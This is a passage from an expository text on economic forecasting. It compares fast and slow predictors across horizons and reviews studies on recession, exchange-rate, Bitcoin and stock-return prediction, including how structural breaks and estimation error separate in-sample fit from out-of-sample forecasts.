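A predictor that beats its rivals one year ahead can lose to them three years ahead, even if the relationships between the variables stay the same, because some predictors are more persistent than others. A variable that returns quickly to its average helps to forecast only the next year or so, while a slow-moving variable with a weaker effect keeps that effect for many years.

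### Two predictors that change places

Suppose two unrelated variables both predict an asset's yearly return. The fast one explains 10 percent of the variance of next year's return and keeps 30 percent of its distance from its average each year (ρ = 0.3). The slow one explains only 4 percent but keeps 95 percent of its distance (ρ = 0.95).

For the total return over h years, R² follows from the one-year R² and ρ by the formula in the section on overlapping outcomes. For the return in year h alone, the fast or slow predictor has shrunk to ρ^(h−1) of its current deviation, so

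R² for year h alone = R²(1) · ρ^(2(h−1))

| Horizon (years) | Total return, fast | Total return, slow | Year h alone, fast | Year h alone, slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

For the total return, the fast predictor still leads at two years but trails at three. It predicts much of the first year's return and almost nothing after that, so each further year adds variance it cannot explain. The slow predictor predicts a little of every year's return, which adds up as the horizon lengthens.

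If the target is growth in a single later year instead of the total, the slow predictor already leads at year two, because the first year no longer counts. "Two years ahead" can mean growth over the next two years or growth in the second year alone, and the two readings can favor different predictors. An investor who will hold an asset for five years needs the total, while a government planning its budget for a particular year needs the figure for that year.

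The slow predictor overtakes the fast one sooner when the gap between their one-year R² values is smaller. For the total return, it leads once its sum 1 + ρ + … + ρ^(h−1) exceeds the fast predictor's sum by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of their one-year R² values, here √2.5, or 1.58. As the horizon grows, the two sums approach 20 and 1.43, a ratio of 14, so even a slow predictor with a one-year R² of just over 0.05 percent would eventually overtake the fast one.

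### The cost of estimating the slow slope

These R² values apply only if the forecaster knows the slopes. The slow predictor's long-horizon slope is harder to estimate because the predictor barely changes from one overlapping outcome to the next. By the variance formula of Boudoukh and colleagues, fifty years of overlapping five-year returns give as precise an estimate of the fast predictor's slope as 31 separate outcomes would, but only as precise an estimate of the slow predictor's slope as 11 would.

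Subtracting the reciprocal of that effective number from the true R² gives a rough out-of-sample R² against the historical average. The next table shows these estimates for total returns with 20 and 50 years of data. They are approximate because the variance formula assumes that returns are almost unpredictable.

| Horizon (years) | Fast, 20 years of data | Slow, 20 years of data | Fast, 50 years of data | Slow, 50 years of data |
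| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | −1.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | −2.1% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | −0.9% | −3.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 5 | −4.0% | −6.7% | 0.8% | 7.1% |

With 50 years of data, the slow predictor still overtakes the fast one at the three-year horizon. With 20 years, the fast predictor is more accurate at every horizon in the table, though neither beats the average at three years or more. The slow predictor needs about 32 years of data to overtake at the three-year horizon and about 24 at the five-year horizon. A historical replay that starts after 20 years and ends after 50 combines forecasts from both situations, so its result depends partly on how many early forecast origins it includes.

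In-sample R² at long horizons can favor the wrong variable. In fifty years of data, a fast-moving predictor with a one-year R² of 10 percent has a t-statistic of 2.3. A slow-moving predictor with a one-year R² of 4 percent has a t-statistic of 1.4, which chance alone often produces, yet its five-year R² would be about four times as high as the fast one's. A slow variable with no predictive power can show a higher five-year R² than a real fast predictor for the same reason, so a researcher who ranks candidates by five-year R² will tend to pick persistent variables whether or not they predict anything.

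### Recessions one, two and three years ahead

In recession forecasting, the best-known predictor is the term spread, which tends to shrink or turn negative before recessions. Measures of the financial cycle, the long swings in credit and property prices, are slower-moving alternatives. Business cycles have usually lasted up to eight years, while financial cycles have lasted around 15 to 20 years since the early 1980s.

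Borio, Drehmann and Xia (2019), in *Predicting recessions*, compared the term spread with two financial-cycle measures as predictors of recessions, using quarterly data for 16 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. They measured the term spread as the ten-year government bond rate minus the three-month money market rate. The first financial-cycle measure combines medium-term swings in credit, the ratio of credit to GDP, and property prices. The second is the debt service ratio, the interest and repayments that households and firms owe relative to income.

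A recession either happens or doesn't, so the usual regression line is a poor fit. Borio and colleagues used a probit model instead:

probability of recession at t+h = Φ(a + b·x(t))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Each predictor is measured in standard deviations from its mean in each country. Suppose a country's recession risk is 12 percent when the composite measure is at its average. A rise of one standard deviation in the measure lifts the risk to 31 percent at one year, where the estimated coefficient is 0.69, and to 23 percent at three years, where it is 0.43.

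They scored the forecasts by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. If a forecaster issues a warning whenever the predicted probability of recession passes some threshold, lowering the threshold catches more recessions but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of recessions caught against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen recession quarter than to a randomly chosen other quarter. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1.

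In-sample, the term spread was informative at one and two years but not at three, while both financial-cycle measures were informative at all three horizons. They also had significantly higher AUCs than the spread at one and two years. Adding the spread to either measure improved the AUC only slightly and not significantly.

Borio and colleagues' out-of-sample forecasts start in 1995 and use coefficients re-estimated every quarter. The term spread lost its in-sample predictive power and did no better than a coin toss at any horizon. The financial-cycle measures, which had beaten a coin toss up to three years ahead in-sample, did so only at one and two years.

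They also ran a version that kept the coefficients estimated up to early 1995, and its AUCs were slightly higher than with updating. This can happen because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks the quarters. With one predictor and fixed coefficients, the probit ranks them in the same order as the predictor does, unless the estimated sign of b is wrong. Updating changes a and b over time, so estimation error can affect the ranking in other ways too.

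The spread may have failed because investors in some countries feared default before a recession, which raised long-term rates and widened the spread when it should have narrowed. This happened in some countries on the euro area's periphery before the 2011–12 debt crisis. Without Ireland, Italy and Spain, the spread's in-sample AUC rises to 0.71 at one year and 0.65 at two, still below those of the financial-cycle measures.

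Two features of the design favor the financial-cycle measures. Borio and colleagues start in 1985 because earlier recessions followed rising inflation and sharply higher short-term rates, with little sign of a financial boom. That is a sensible reason, but it selects the period in which the financial cycle mattered most. Their composite measure also builds on a 2012 paper, written when interest in the subject had revived after the 2008 crisis. A simulated 1995 forecast that uses this measure therefore includes a choice that the crisis had influenced.

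### When the definition of the target reverses the result

The main target is whether the economy will be in recession in one particular quarter, h years from now. In half of the recession quarters, the economy had also been in recession one year earlier. The model's one-year score therefore partly reflects how well it forecasts that a recession will continue, but policymakers mostly want to know whether one is about to start.

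Borio and colleagues therefore also modeled whether a recession begins in the first, second or third year ahead. They dropped recession quarters from the data, along with pre-recession quarters that belonged to the other two years. The table gives the in-sample coefficients for both targets, with brackets around those that are not significant at the 5 percent level.

| Years ahead | In recession: composite | In recession: debt service | In recession: spread | Recession begins: composite | Recession begins: debt service | Recession begins: spread |
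| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 | −0.35 | 0.95 | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.83 | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.16 | (−0.08) | 0.53 | (0.02) | −0.15 |

At three years, debt service beats the term spread on the first target and loses to it on the second. This may be because some of debt service's apparent three-year power comes from predicting recessions at much shorter horizons. For example, the US recession that began in late 2007 lasted seven quarters, so the three-year version of the first target flags seven quarters from late 2004 to the middle of 2006, the last of which is only a year and a half before the recession started. The composite measure is significant on both targets at every horizon.

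### The United States and its three recessions

The term spread does far better for the United States alone than in the full panel. Its in-sample AUC at one year is 0.93, not significantly different from the debt service ratio's 0.96. At three years the spread is still significant and debt service is not, the opposite of the full-panel ranking. The spread performs as well out of sample as in-sample, and debt service has an out-of-sample AUC of 0.98 at one year and 0.82 at two with fixed coefficients.

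These scores rest on three recessions, which together lasted 14 quarters. The fixed coefficients come from data before 1995, which contain only one of the three. In those years debt service separates recession from non-recession quarters perfectly at the one-year horizon, so the best-fitting coefficient is infinite. An AUC near 1 from the two later recessions is encouraging, but a single recession of a different kind could change it. Borio and colleagues themselves advise taking the US results "with a large pinch of salt".

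Results from other countries suggest that no single predictor wins everywhere. Chinn and Ferrara (2023), in *Predicting Recessions and Growth with Financial Indicators*, fitted separate one-year-ahead recession probits for eight advanced economies. With data from 1970, the spread and the short-term interest rate gave a pseudo-R² (a rough equivalent of R² for probits) of 0.41 in Canada and 0.31 in the United States, but 0.02 in Italy, where the spread had the wrong sign. With data from 1995, adding debt service to a model that already included the foreign term spread and an index of financial conditions raised the pseudo-R² from 0.14 to 0.53 in Italy and from 0.16 to 0.47 in the United Kingdom. Debt service had the wrong sign in Canada and Sweden. These results are all in-sample, with five predictors and few recessions per country, so much of the improvement could come from fitting noise,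 as described earlier.

### Exchange rates: what long horizons seemed to show

In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the economic models of the 1970s could not predict exchange rates better than a forecast of no change, even when given the actual later values of variables such as interest rates. "No change" is the best forecast for a random walk, a series whose changes nobody can forecast. In *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, Engel and Wu (2023) call achieving lower squared errors than this forecast the "gold standard" for exchange-rate models.

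Economic conditions might predict exchange rates better over several years than over a month, because day-to-day noise could average out. Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, regressed multi-period changes in the exchange rate on the gap between the rate and its "fundamental value", the level that economic conditions imply. Both the slopes and R² rose with the horizon, even after a bootstrap correction for small-sample bias. The out-of-sample forecasts also generally beat a no-change forecast at the longer horizons.

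That was stronger evidence than a rising R² alone, because it included both a simulated distribution and a replay. But the bootstrap had to assume how exchange rates and fundamentals behave when nothing is predictable, and later work disputed that assumption. Kilian (1997), in *Exchange rates and Fundamentals*, developed a different bootstrap and checked it on simulated data. He found that long-horizon tests had no more power than short-horizon ones against plausible alternatives. If that is right, stronger results at longer horizons probably come from tests that reject too often. The journal version, *Exchange Rates and Monetary Fundamentals* (Kilian 1999), found some evidence that four major exchange rates are predictable, but none that they are more predictable at longer horizons.

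A related objection is that Mark's regression makes sense only if the exchange rate and its fundamental value are cointegrated, meaning that each may wander without limit but the gap between them keeps returning to a stable average. If it doesn't, the regression relates one wandering series to another, and such regressions often show a strong relationship where none exists. Groen (1999), in *Long horizon predictability of exchange rates*, found that the in-sample fit was not significant after corrections for overlap and for this problem. Out-of-sample predictive power was very weak, especially over a longer test period than earlier papers had used, and he attributed the failure to a lack of cointegration.

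Defenders of the models proposed changing the test and using more data. Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 that in many standard models, under certain conditions, exchange-rate changes are almost impossible to forecast even if the model is right, because today's rate already reflects what people expect of future conditions. On that view, failing to beat a forecast of no change is weak evidence against the model. In *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, Engel, Mark and West proposed several ways to judge the models other than by their forecasts. They also found that out-of-sample forecasting power improves with long horizons and with panels, which estimate one relationship from many currencies at once.

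In 2013, Barbara Rossi surveyed well over a hundred papers and concluded that economic variables predict exchange rates only at some times and for some choices of predictor, horizon, model and test. The evidence was clearest for linear models with few estimated coefficients, where estimation error should do the least harm.

### A five-year R² of 76 percent from a random walk

Engel and Wu then showed that a false result can look convincing. They forecast the dollar against nine other currencies from 1999 to March 2020, at horizons of one month to five years. They compared measures of global financial risk, which recent studies had used as predictors, with a simpler predictor, the current level of the exchange rate. Neither worked well at one month. At one, three and five years, the level had a higher R² than every risk measure, and at five years it also forecast better out of sample than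 all of them.

The table compares results for the average of the nine currencies with results from 5,000 artificial histories in which the exchange rate is a random walk.

| Horizon | Slope on the level | R² | Share of random walks with a higher R² | Clark-West statistic | Share of random walks with a higher statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | −0.014 | 0.3% | 64% | −0.98 | 81% |
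| 1 year | −0.219 | 11% | 49% | 1.85 | 79% |
| 3 years | −0.689 | 48% | 25% | 3.44 | 36% |
| 5 years | −1.111 | 76% | 9% | 2.96 | 52% |

The Clark-West statistic compares rolling out-of-sample forecasts with a forecast of no change. By the usual critical value of 1.645, the level beats the no-change forecast at one, three and five years. But at five years, more than half of the random walks produce a statistic larger than 2.96. The in-sample and out-of-sample tests both failed here because they used critical values that don't hold for a persistent predictor at a long horizon.

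The illusion comes from the slope bias described earlier, which is strongest here because the predictor and the outcome share the same shocks. Setting ρ = 1 in Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson's formula gives an expected slope of −4h/T for a useless predictor. With 255 months of data, the expected slopes at the four horizons are −0.016, −0.19, −0.56 and −0.94, compared with measured slopes of −0.014, −0.219, −0.689 and −1.111. The formula is only a guide at ρ = 1, since it assumes the predictor returns to a mean, but it accounts for most of the slope at every horizon.

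Once Engel and Wu used simulated critical values, the euro was the only individual currency whose forecasts significantly beat a no-change forecast. They also ran simulations for the real exchange rate, which adjusts for price levels, and the 12 risk measures. At the 5 percent level, three of these 13 variables passed the out-of-sample test at three years and none passed at the other horizons, which is about what chance would produce in 52 tests.

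The simulations show that the long-horizon evidence is weaker than it appeared, but this doesn't prove that the dollar is a random walk. Twenty-one years contain only four non-overlapping five-year changes, and the five-year R² is close to significant. Engel and Wu say they hesitate to call the in-sample evidence definitive.

A model's in-sample fit can improve without its forecasts improving. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) found that standard models now explain the dollar's movements well, though they fit poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They attribute the improvement to better monetary policy. A model that explains the dollar's movement this month using this month's interest rates and risk measures still needs forecasts of those variables to predict the dollar over the next five years.

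### Bitcoin: no change against a trend

A forecast of no change was hard to beat for exchange rates at any horizon. For an asset with a strong trend, it can be the best forecast over a month and a poor one over two years. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, tested ten methods of forecasting the price of Bitcoin. At the start of each year from 2014 to 2024, they fitted every method to the earlier data and forecast the price 1 to 24 months ahead, which gives 11 forecasts for each method at each horizon.

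One candidate was a power law with two coefficients, which is a straight line when both the price and the time since Bitcoin's launch are in logarithms. Another was a sum of S-shaped curves, one for each of three past waves of growth, with ten coefficients in total. The S-curves fit the whole history far better, by 2,547 points of AIC. The table gives average forecast errors in log₁₀ of the price, so an error of 0.30 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

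| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.087 | 0.172 | 0.265 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.675 |
| Power law | 0.367 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.349 |
| Three S-curves | 0.281 | 0.396 | 0.454 | 0.762 | 0.669 | 0.805 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.386 | 0.737 | 0.930 | 1.162 |
| p-value, no change against power law | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.717 | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.079 |

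The no-change forecast wins at horizons up to six months, and the power law wins from twelve months on. The no-change forecast's error starts small and grows as the price drifts from its starting point. The power law ignores the current price, so even its one-month forecast is off by the price's distance from the trend, but that error grows little with the horizon. The no-change error therefore eventually exceeds the power law's. A forecast that started at the current price and moved gradually back to the trend might do well at both short and long horizons, but none of the ten methods does this.

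The three-S-curve model fits best in-sample but is among the worst forecasters at two years. It cannot represent a fourth wave, so each fitted curve flattens out after the last wave in its data. A ninth-degree polynomial, which also has ten coefficients, had an average error of 6,773 orders of magnitude at 24 months.

Baquero and Menezes report that the power law beats every standard time-series method at 12 to 24 months at the 5 percent level. That is true of the four methods they put in that group, such as the random walk with drift, but the group excludes the no-change forecast. Against that forecast, the most demanding of the simple benchmarks here, the power law's advantage is not significant at any horizon. With 11 forecasts and overlapping two-year outcomes, the test could easily miss a real difference. The apparent law could also be just one long rise in one asset. Their own checks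 add to that doubt, because the estimated exponent runs from about 5.7 to 16.5 depending on which date they count time from.

The best training data can also depend on the horizon. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, trained the same neural network on different selections of past months to forecast US stock returns. Six months chosen mainly from the recent past worked best for returns 5 to 15 minutes ahead, while months drawn evenly from a longer history worked best at 60 and 120 minutes. These horizons are far shorter than the multi-year ones in this literature. Accuracy at five minutes also fell by more than 90% from the first half of 2025 to the second, so the ranking may not last.

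### Testing all horizons together

The Bitcoin table has six p-values for one comparison, and a reader has to combine them, because picking the best horizon is another search over results. If the six tests were independent, at least one would pass at the 5 percent level by chance 26 percent of the time. Forecast errors at neighboring horizons are strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5 percent. Separate tests can also miss a model that is slightly better at every horizon but not significantly better at any.

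In 2021 the econometrician Rogier Quaedvlieg proposed comparing the whole path of forecasts at once. His tests use two definitions of a better model:

- Under uniform superiority, the model has to be more accurate at every horizon. The test statistic is the smallest of the t-statistics at the separate horizons, so one bad horizon is enough to fail.
- Under average superiority, the model has to be more accurate on a weighted average of the horizons, so a gain at one horizon can make up for a loss at another.

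The critical values come from a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive forecast dates and keeps all horizons for a date together, which preserves the correlation between horizons.

On the Bitcoin results, neither the power law nor the no-change forecast could be uniformly better, because each loses clearly at one end. With equal weights on the six horizons, the power law's average error is 0.34 and the no-change forecast's is 0.37. A forecaster who cares only about the next quarter would put all the weight on the first two horizons, where the no-change forecast wins easily. Squaring the errors gives long horizons more influence, since errors there are larger. When two predictors change places as the horizon grows, like the fast and slow ones above, which one is better on average always depends on how the user weights the horizons.

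If a sample contains only four separate five-year periods, adding the five-year horizon to a joint test of shorter horizons provides very little extra information, and the test's bootstrap has few distinct blocks to resample.

### How far ahead forecasts carry information

Since forecasts of a stationary series converge to its mean, at some horizon they stop being more accurate than the mean. One natural way to find that horizon is to compare the forecast's MSFE with the variance of the outcome, which is the MSFE of always forecasting the mean. The limit is the longest horizon at which the forecast's MSFE is smaller. Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel developed tests for this limit and applied them to professional forecasts of the main macroeconomic variables. They concluded that the forecasts are barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead.

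Predictors stop being useful at shorter horizons in practice than in theory, because estimation error outweighs small amounts of predictability. In the two-predictor example, with fifty years of data, estimating a slope for a single later year adds error equal to about 2 percent of the outcome's variance. The fast predictor explains 0.9 percent of the return's variance in year two, so it is useful only for the first year. The slow predictor explains 4 percent at first and falls below 2 percent after six or seven years. With more data, both predictors would stay useful for longer.

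For recessions, an AUC of 0.5 marks the same boundary. In the panel, the term spread stayed above it out to two years in-sample and zero years out of sample, while the financial-cycle measures did so out to three years in-sample and two out of sample. Exchange rates seemed to follow the opposite pattern, unpredictable at one month and highly predictable at five years. This can happen when noise hides a slow pull toward some value at short horizons, but a random walk produced the same pattern in the simulations.

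A cumulated outcome can hide the horizon beyond which a predictor stops improving forecasts. The slow predictor explains 25.8 percent of the variation in the total return over ten years, but only 1.6 percent of the variation in the return in year ten, which is less than the accuracy lost by estimating that year's slope. Nearly all the usable information in the ten-year forecast concerns the first six or seven years. A researcher can detect this by forecasting each year separately, or by checking whether the ten-year forecast beats a seven-year forecast with the historical average added for the last three years.

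## Stock-return predictors that fitted well and then failed

Estimation error, selection and overlap can all ruin a forecast even if the predictor's effect never changes. Forecasts can also fail because the relationship changes, and economists have studied this most closely in US stock returns. Welch and Goyal ran the same tests on the best-known predictors of the equity premium. They covered valuation ratios (based on dividends, earnings and book value), interest rates and their spreads, inflation, stock market volatility, companies' share issues, and investment relative to capital. Their annual and five-year returns go back as far as 1871 and their monthly returns to 1927, although many predictors start later. The benchmark forecast is the average premium up to the forecast origin. Except where noted, forecasts start once a predictor has 20 years of data.

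### One year ahead

Twelve of the sixteen individual predictors were not significant in-sample over their full history. The dividend-price ratio, for example, had an R² of 0.49 percent. All twelve also forecast worse than the historical average. The other four were significant at the 10 percent level, as was a regression that used all the predictors.

- The equity share of issuing is the value of new shares as a fraction of all new shares and debt that companies issue.
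- Net equity expansion is net share issues over twelve months relative to the market's value.
- The investment-capital ratio compares private investment with the existing capital stock.
- Book-to-market compares the accounting value of the Dow Jones companies with their market value.

The table gives R² for these five regressions, adjusted for the number of coefficients. The "full-sample line" is fitted to all years but scored only on the years named.

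| Predictor | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Full-sample line, test years | Full-sample line, 1976–2005 | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All predictors together | 13.81% | −139.03% | 2.62% | – | – |
| Equity share of issuing | 9.15% | 2.04% | 2.81% | −10.36% | −15.33% |
| Net equity expansion | 8.15% | −5.07% | −4.21% | −5.14% | −8.63% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.63% | −1.77% | −0.25% | −8.09% | −18.02% |
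| Book-to-market | 3.20% | −1.72% | 1.13% | −12.37% | −29.31% |

The regression with the best fit made by far the worst forecasts. The square root of its MSFE was 5.97 percentage points a year higher than the historical average's. The obvious explanation is that it had too many coefficients for too few years of data, but that may not be the only reason. The gap was slightly larger, at 6.19 points, for forecasts starting in 1965, which used at least 38 years of data.

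Net equity expansion failed for another reason. Over the test years, even the regression line fitted to the full sample predicted returns less accurately than the average return did, so better estimates of the coefficients would not have helped much. The predictor fitted well in the early 1930s, before its first forecast, but not afterwards.

From 1976 to 2005, all four full-sample lines did worse than the mean. Some of this could be bad luck. If a predictor had a constant true R² of 5 percent, its R² over any 30 years would vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Net equity expansion's R² of −5 percent would then be unremarkable, but the values of −10 to −12 percent for book-to-market and the equity share of issuing would be rare. The four failures are not independent evidence, because they concern the same 30 years of returns.

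Welch and Goyal also ran a standard stability test, which rejected a constant relationship for every monthly model and most annual ones. The test is also sensitive to changes in volatility, and stock returns were far more volatile in the 1930s than later, so a rejection may not mean that the slope changed.

### Plotting the errors year by year

A single R² doesn't show when a predictor worked, so Welch and Goyal plotted a running total of the benchmark average's squared error minus the model's. The line rises in years when the model forecast better than the average and falls in years when it forecast worse. In the invented data from the first section, the total goes from −1.9 in year 7 to −10.6 in year 8, then recovers to −6.7 and −4.2. Readers can find the result for a later start date by moving the zero line to the total at that date, so one plot covers every possible start.

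For many predictors, much of the rise comes from the recession that followed the 1973 oil shock. The S&P 500 index fell from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974, and was back at 95.19 by June 1975. Such years dominate a sum of squared errors. Suppose the premium is 35 points below the historical average and a predictor forecast 10 points below it. The predictor's squared error is 625, against 1,225 for the historical average, a gain of 600. With the standard deviation of 17.79 percent given earlier, a predictor with an R² of 2 percent gains about 6 in an ordinary year, so this one forecast gains as much as nearly 100 ordinary years.

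The oil shock accounts for over half of the dividend-price ratio's gains in its best period, 1937 to 1984, and for about half of the investment-capital ratio's gains. Book-to-market forecast returns very well until the shock and poorly from 1975 to 2000. The equity share of issuing was the only predictor in the table with a significant out-of-sample result, and that result came from the few years of the oil shock.

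There is a case for counting those years as a single success, because they were consecutive years of one unusual episode. But a forecaster could have identified the episode in advance only through a model, so a model that did so deserves some credit. The following 30 years are less ambiguous, because no predictor in the annual tests did well over them without using later data.

### Five years ahead

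The ranking changes at the five-year horizon. The table covers the same predictors plus the dividend-price ratio, which becomes significant in-sample.

| Predictor | In-sample R², five years | Out-of-sample R², five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All predictors together | 41.48% | −499.83% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 33.99% | 12.99% |
| Book-to-market | 10.78% | −13.06% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 10.24% | −1.19% |
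| Equity share of issuing | 9.50% | −2.35% |
| Net equity expansion | 6.59% | −3.46% |

At the longer horizon, the equity share of issuing, the best annual forecaster, is no longer significant in-sample and forecasts worse than the average. The investment-capital ratio forecasts slightly worse than the average at one year but clearly better at the longer horizon. It also did well over the last 30 years, with an out-of-sample R² of 28 percent. The fit is higher than at one year for five of the six predictors, as expected arithmetically when predictors are persistent, but only one of them forecasts better than the average.

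The investment-capital ratio's success depends on the market's fall after 2000. The next table gives total five-year log premiums for the forecasts that Welch and Goyal single out.

| Forecast made in | Years covered | Actual | Historical average | Investment-capital ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1996–2000 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1996 | 1997–2001 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1997 | 1998–2002 | −0.23 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
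| 1998 | 1999–2003 | −0.19 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| 1999 | 2000–2004 | −0.25 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| 2000 | 2001–2005 | −0.08 | 0.34 | −0.06 |

The ratio's first two forecasts were less accurate than the average, and its next four were much more accurate. Those four forecast periods all include 2001 and 2002, so they are closer to one success than to four. The whole test has fewer than eight separate five-year periods. Welch and Goyal call the ratio promising but decline to endorse it on so few observations.

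Smoothing the valuation ratios did not make them reliable out-of-sample predictors. Welch and Goyal tried 90 combinations that average dividends or earnings over several years, at all three horizons. Of the 27 that were significant in-sample, five were also positive and significant out-of-sample, and none of those five did well in the last three decades. The price ratio based on ten years of earnings has a five-year in-sample R² of 16.47 percent, but its out-of-sample R² is −2.85 percent for forecasts starting in 1902 and −25.65 percent for forecasts starting in 1965.

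### How a break separates fit from forecasts

Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, explain why a relationship that ends can leave a good fit and bad forecasts. In their simplest case, an outcome has mean α until a break and mean zero afterwards. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the competing model forecasts the average of all past outcomes, so its forecasts are still pulled toward α after the break. A slope that disappears has much the same effect.

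Suppose there are T periods, the first forecast comes after a share λ of them, and the break comes later, after a share λB. This setup ignores estimation noise.

1. Before the break, the model's forecast is α, which is right, so it gains α² on the benchmark each period. The total gain is α²·T·(λB − λ).
2. After the break the model still averages in the old data. At date t its forecast is α·λB·T/t, which shrinks only slowly toward zero. The squared errors add up to α²·T·(λB − λB²).
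3. The net gain is the first total minus the second, or α²·T·(λB² − λ).

The model therefore beats the benchmark over the test period only if λB² is larger than λ. With 100 years of data and a first forecast after year 40, the break has to come after year 63. If the relationship ends in year 60, the predictor loses out of sample even though it worked for 20 of the 60 test years. If the relationship ends before the first forecast, every forecast is worse than the benchmark's. The in-sample F-test still detects the relationship in a large enough sample, wherever the break falls, because the average relationship over all years is not zero.

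Simulations confirm this in samples of ordinary size. Clark and McCracken generated 10,000 samples of 200 observations in which one variable helps predict another for only part of the time. They made one-period forecasts of the last 33 observations in each sample. The table gives the share of samples in which each test favors the model with the predictor at the 5 percent level.

| When the predictor works | In-sample F-test | Out-of-sample MSE-F test |
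| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| Until observation 100 | 95.7% | 11.6% |
| From observation 101 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| From observation 176 | 17.2% | 34.4% |

The in-sample test gives nearly the same result whether a relationship began or ended halfway through the sample, although only one that began halfway is useful for forecasting. Out-of-sample tests mostly show whether the predictor works near the end of the sample, and they detect a very recent relationship more often than the in-sample test does.

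Clark and McCracken used the term spread to forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead, with data from the 1950s to 2000, and found a break in 1984. Before the break, a spread one percentage point wider was associated with annualized growth about 2.0 points higher in the next quarter. Afterwards, the effect was about 0.3 points and not significantly different from zero. The spread is highly significant over the full sample, but its out-of-sample R² against a model with only past growth is 17 percent for 1971–85 and −61 percent for 1986–2000.

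To test whether the break could produce this pattern, they simulated the estimated equations with and without it. Without the break, the spread passed the MSE-F test in 74.5 percent of samples for the first period and 79.7 percent for the second. With the break, the rates were 96.4 and 1.1 percent. The break therefore explains the results much better than bad luck under a stable relationship.

### Why a longer horizon makes a break worse

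At an h-year horizon, the newest completed outcome starts h years before the forecast origin, so evidence of a break arrives late. Suppose a predictor works for yearly returns until the end of year 40 and then stops. The first one-year forecast to fail is made at the end of year 40, and the forecaster sees the result a year later. A ten-year forecast made at the end of year 35 already covers five years after the break. Ten-year forecasts made at the end of year 40 rely entirely on the old relationship, because there are no data yet from after the break. The first ten-year outcome that falls entirely after the break is not complete until the end of year 50.

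The next table shows how the slope estimate changes after the break. The calculation assumes a predictor so persistent that it hardly changes within ten years, and gives every pair of observations equal weight. Each entry is the percentage of the old slope that remains in the estimate, when the true slope for new forecasts is zero.

| End of year | One-year returns, all data | Ten-year returns, all data | One-year returns, latest 20 pairs | Ten-year returns, latest 20 pairs |
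| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 45 | 89% | 96% | 75% | 93% |
| 50 | 80% | 87% | 50% | 73% |
| 60 | 67% | 70% | 0% | 23% |

With all the data, both estimates adapt slowly and the horizon adds only a little delay. With a rolling window, the usual defense against breaks, the delay matters much more. Twenty years after the break, the ten-year slope still reflects the old relationship, while the one-year slope no longer does. The ten-year slope is also very noisy, because a window of 20 overlapping ten-year returns contains fewer than three separate ones. An iterated forecast has an advantage here, since its one-year slope uses data up to the forecast origin.

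### Restricting the forecasts

Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would use these regressions unmodified. A regression on a short sample can easily produce a slope with the wrong sign. In the early 1930s, for example, the earnings-price ratio was very high, which should point to high returns, but the estimated slope was negative and so was the forecast premium. Campbell and Thompson therefore set the slope to zero when its sign differed from the one theory implies, and replaced negative forecast premiums with zero.

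With both restrictions, four valuation ratios and three predictors based on Treasury yields had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2 percent for annual returns. Net share issuance and the consumption-wealth ratio improved but still predicted returns less accurately than the historical average did.

The sign restriction works because it discards estimates that must be mostly noise. In the earlier example, with a true R² of 1 percent and 50 observations, the true slope is 0.71 standard errors above zero, so the estimate has the wrong sign in about 24 percent of samples. Estimating the slope adds 2 percent of the noise variance to the mean squared forecast error, and setting the wrong-signed estimates to zero reduces this to about 1.3 percent. Leaving the predictor out is still better, since it adds only 1 percent, but the restriction lowers the break-even sample from 99 observations to about 70.

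Setting a floor of zero on the forecast limits the damage when a predictor moves outside the range used to estimate its slope. For the dividend-price ratio, the floor mattered in the 1960s and 1990s, when valuation ratios were unusually low and the regression predicted unusually low returns.

Campbell and Thompson went further with valuation ratios and removed the estimated slope altogether. In a steady state, a company's growth equals the fraction of earnings it keeps times its return on equity, which gives

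expected return = D/P + (1 − D/E)·ROE

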